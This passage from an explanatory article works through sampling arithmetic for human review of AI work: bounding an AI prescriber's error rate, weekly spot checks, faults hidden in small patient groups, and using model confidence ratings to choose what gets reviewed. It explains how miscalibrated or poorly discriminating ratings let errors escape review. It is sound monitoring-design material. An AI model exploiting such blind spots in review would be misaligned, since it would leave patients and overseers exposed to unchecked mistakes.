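If the error rate were 3%, 100 prescriptions would all be correct only about 5% of the time, so 100 correct prescriptions are good evidence that the rate is below 3%. After 500 correct prescriptions, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.6%. But an error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. These figures assume that the physician notices every mistake, which the trial with planted errors gives reason to doubt.

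Weekly samples can help detect a change. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 50, and a new fault makes 2% of prescriptions wrong. The sample has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty prescription in the first week, and a 98% chance within four weeks. On average, though, it will include only one of the 20 faulty prescriptions written each week. The other 19 patients benefit only if someone investigates that prescription and looks for similar cases.

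Random samples are worst at finding faults concentrated in a small group. If the AI always mishandles a group that makes up 1% of patients, a weekly sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. If the physician suspects a problem with that group, checking all ten of its patients would expose the fault immediately. Returning to full review would also be sensible whenever the company changes the underlying model, since the first 500 patients are evidence about the old one.

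### Letting the model choose what gets reviewed

Instead of sampling at random, a reviewer could concentrate on the answers that the model is least sure about. With the same symbols as before, reviewing an answer is worthwhile if

R < (1 − p)(1 − m)(L − H)

The right-hand side is the chance that the answer is wrong and the reviewer notices, multiplied by the time saved by catching the error. Suppose the 60-minute job gets a 20-minute review that misses a fifth of errors, and each missed error wastes 10 hours. Review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 4.6%. If the model's confidence ratings were well calibrated, the reviewer could skip every answer rated above 95.4%. But if the model rates answers at 97% when only 85% of them are right, the reviewer will skip answers that needed checking.

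The ratings also have to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is the quality that Rabanser and colleagues found had barely improved. Suppose that 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong and someone has time to review the 200 with the lowest ratings. The table assumes that the ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the reviewer catches every error in those 200:

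| How the 200 answers are chosen | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 80 |
| Discrimination of 0.54, as for the most accurate agent in the Princeton study | 24 | 76 |
| Discrimination of 0.67, the average for its five most accurate agents | 38 | 62 |
| Discrimination of 0.90 | 76 | 24 |

At 0.67, the ratings nearly double the number of errors a reviewer catches, so they are useful for deciding what to read first. But they are a poor reason to skip the rest when mistakes would be serious, because most of the errors are in the answers with higher confidence ratings.

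Discrimination varies between tasks, so someone who wants to rely on the ratings should measure it on their own work. They can do this with little effort by checking a random sample of the answers that would otherwise go unreviewed. At a discrimination of 0.67, about 8% of those answers would be wrong, which is not much better than the 10% error rate across all the answers. A sample of 50 would contain about four errors, and a reviewer who found that many would know not to skip the rest.
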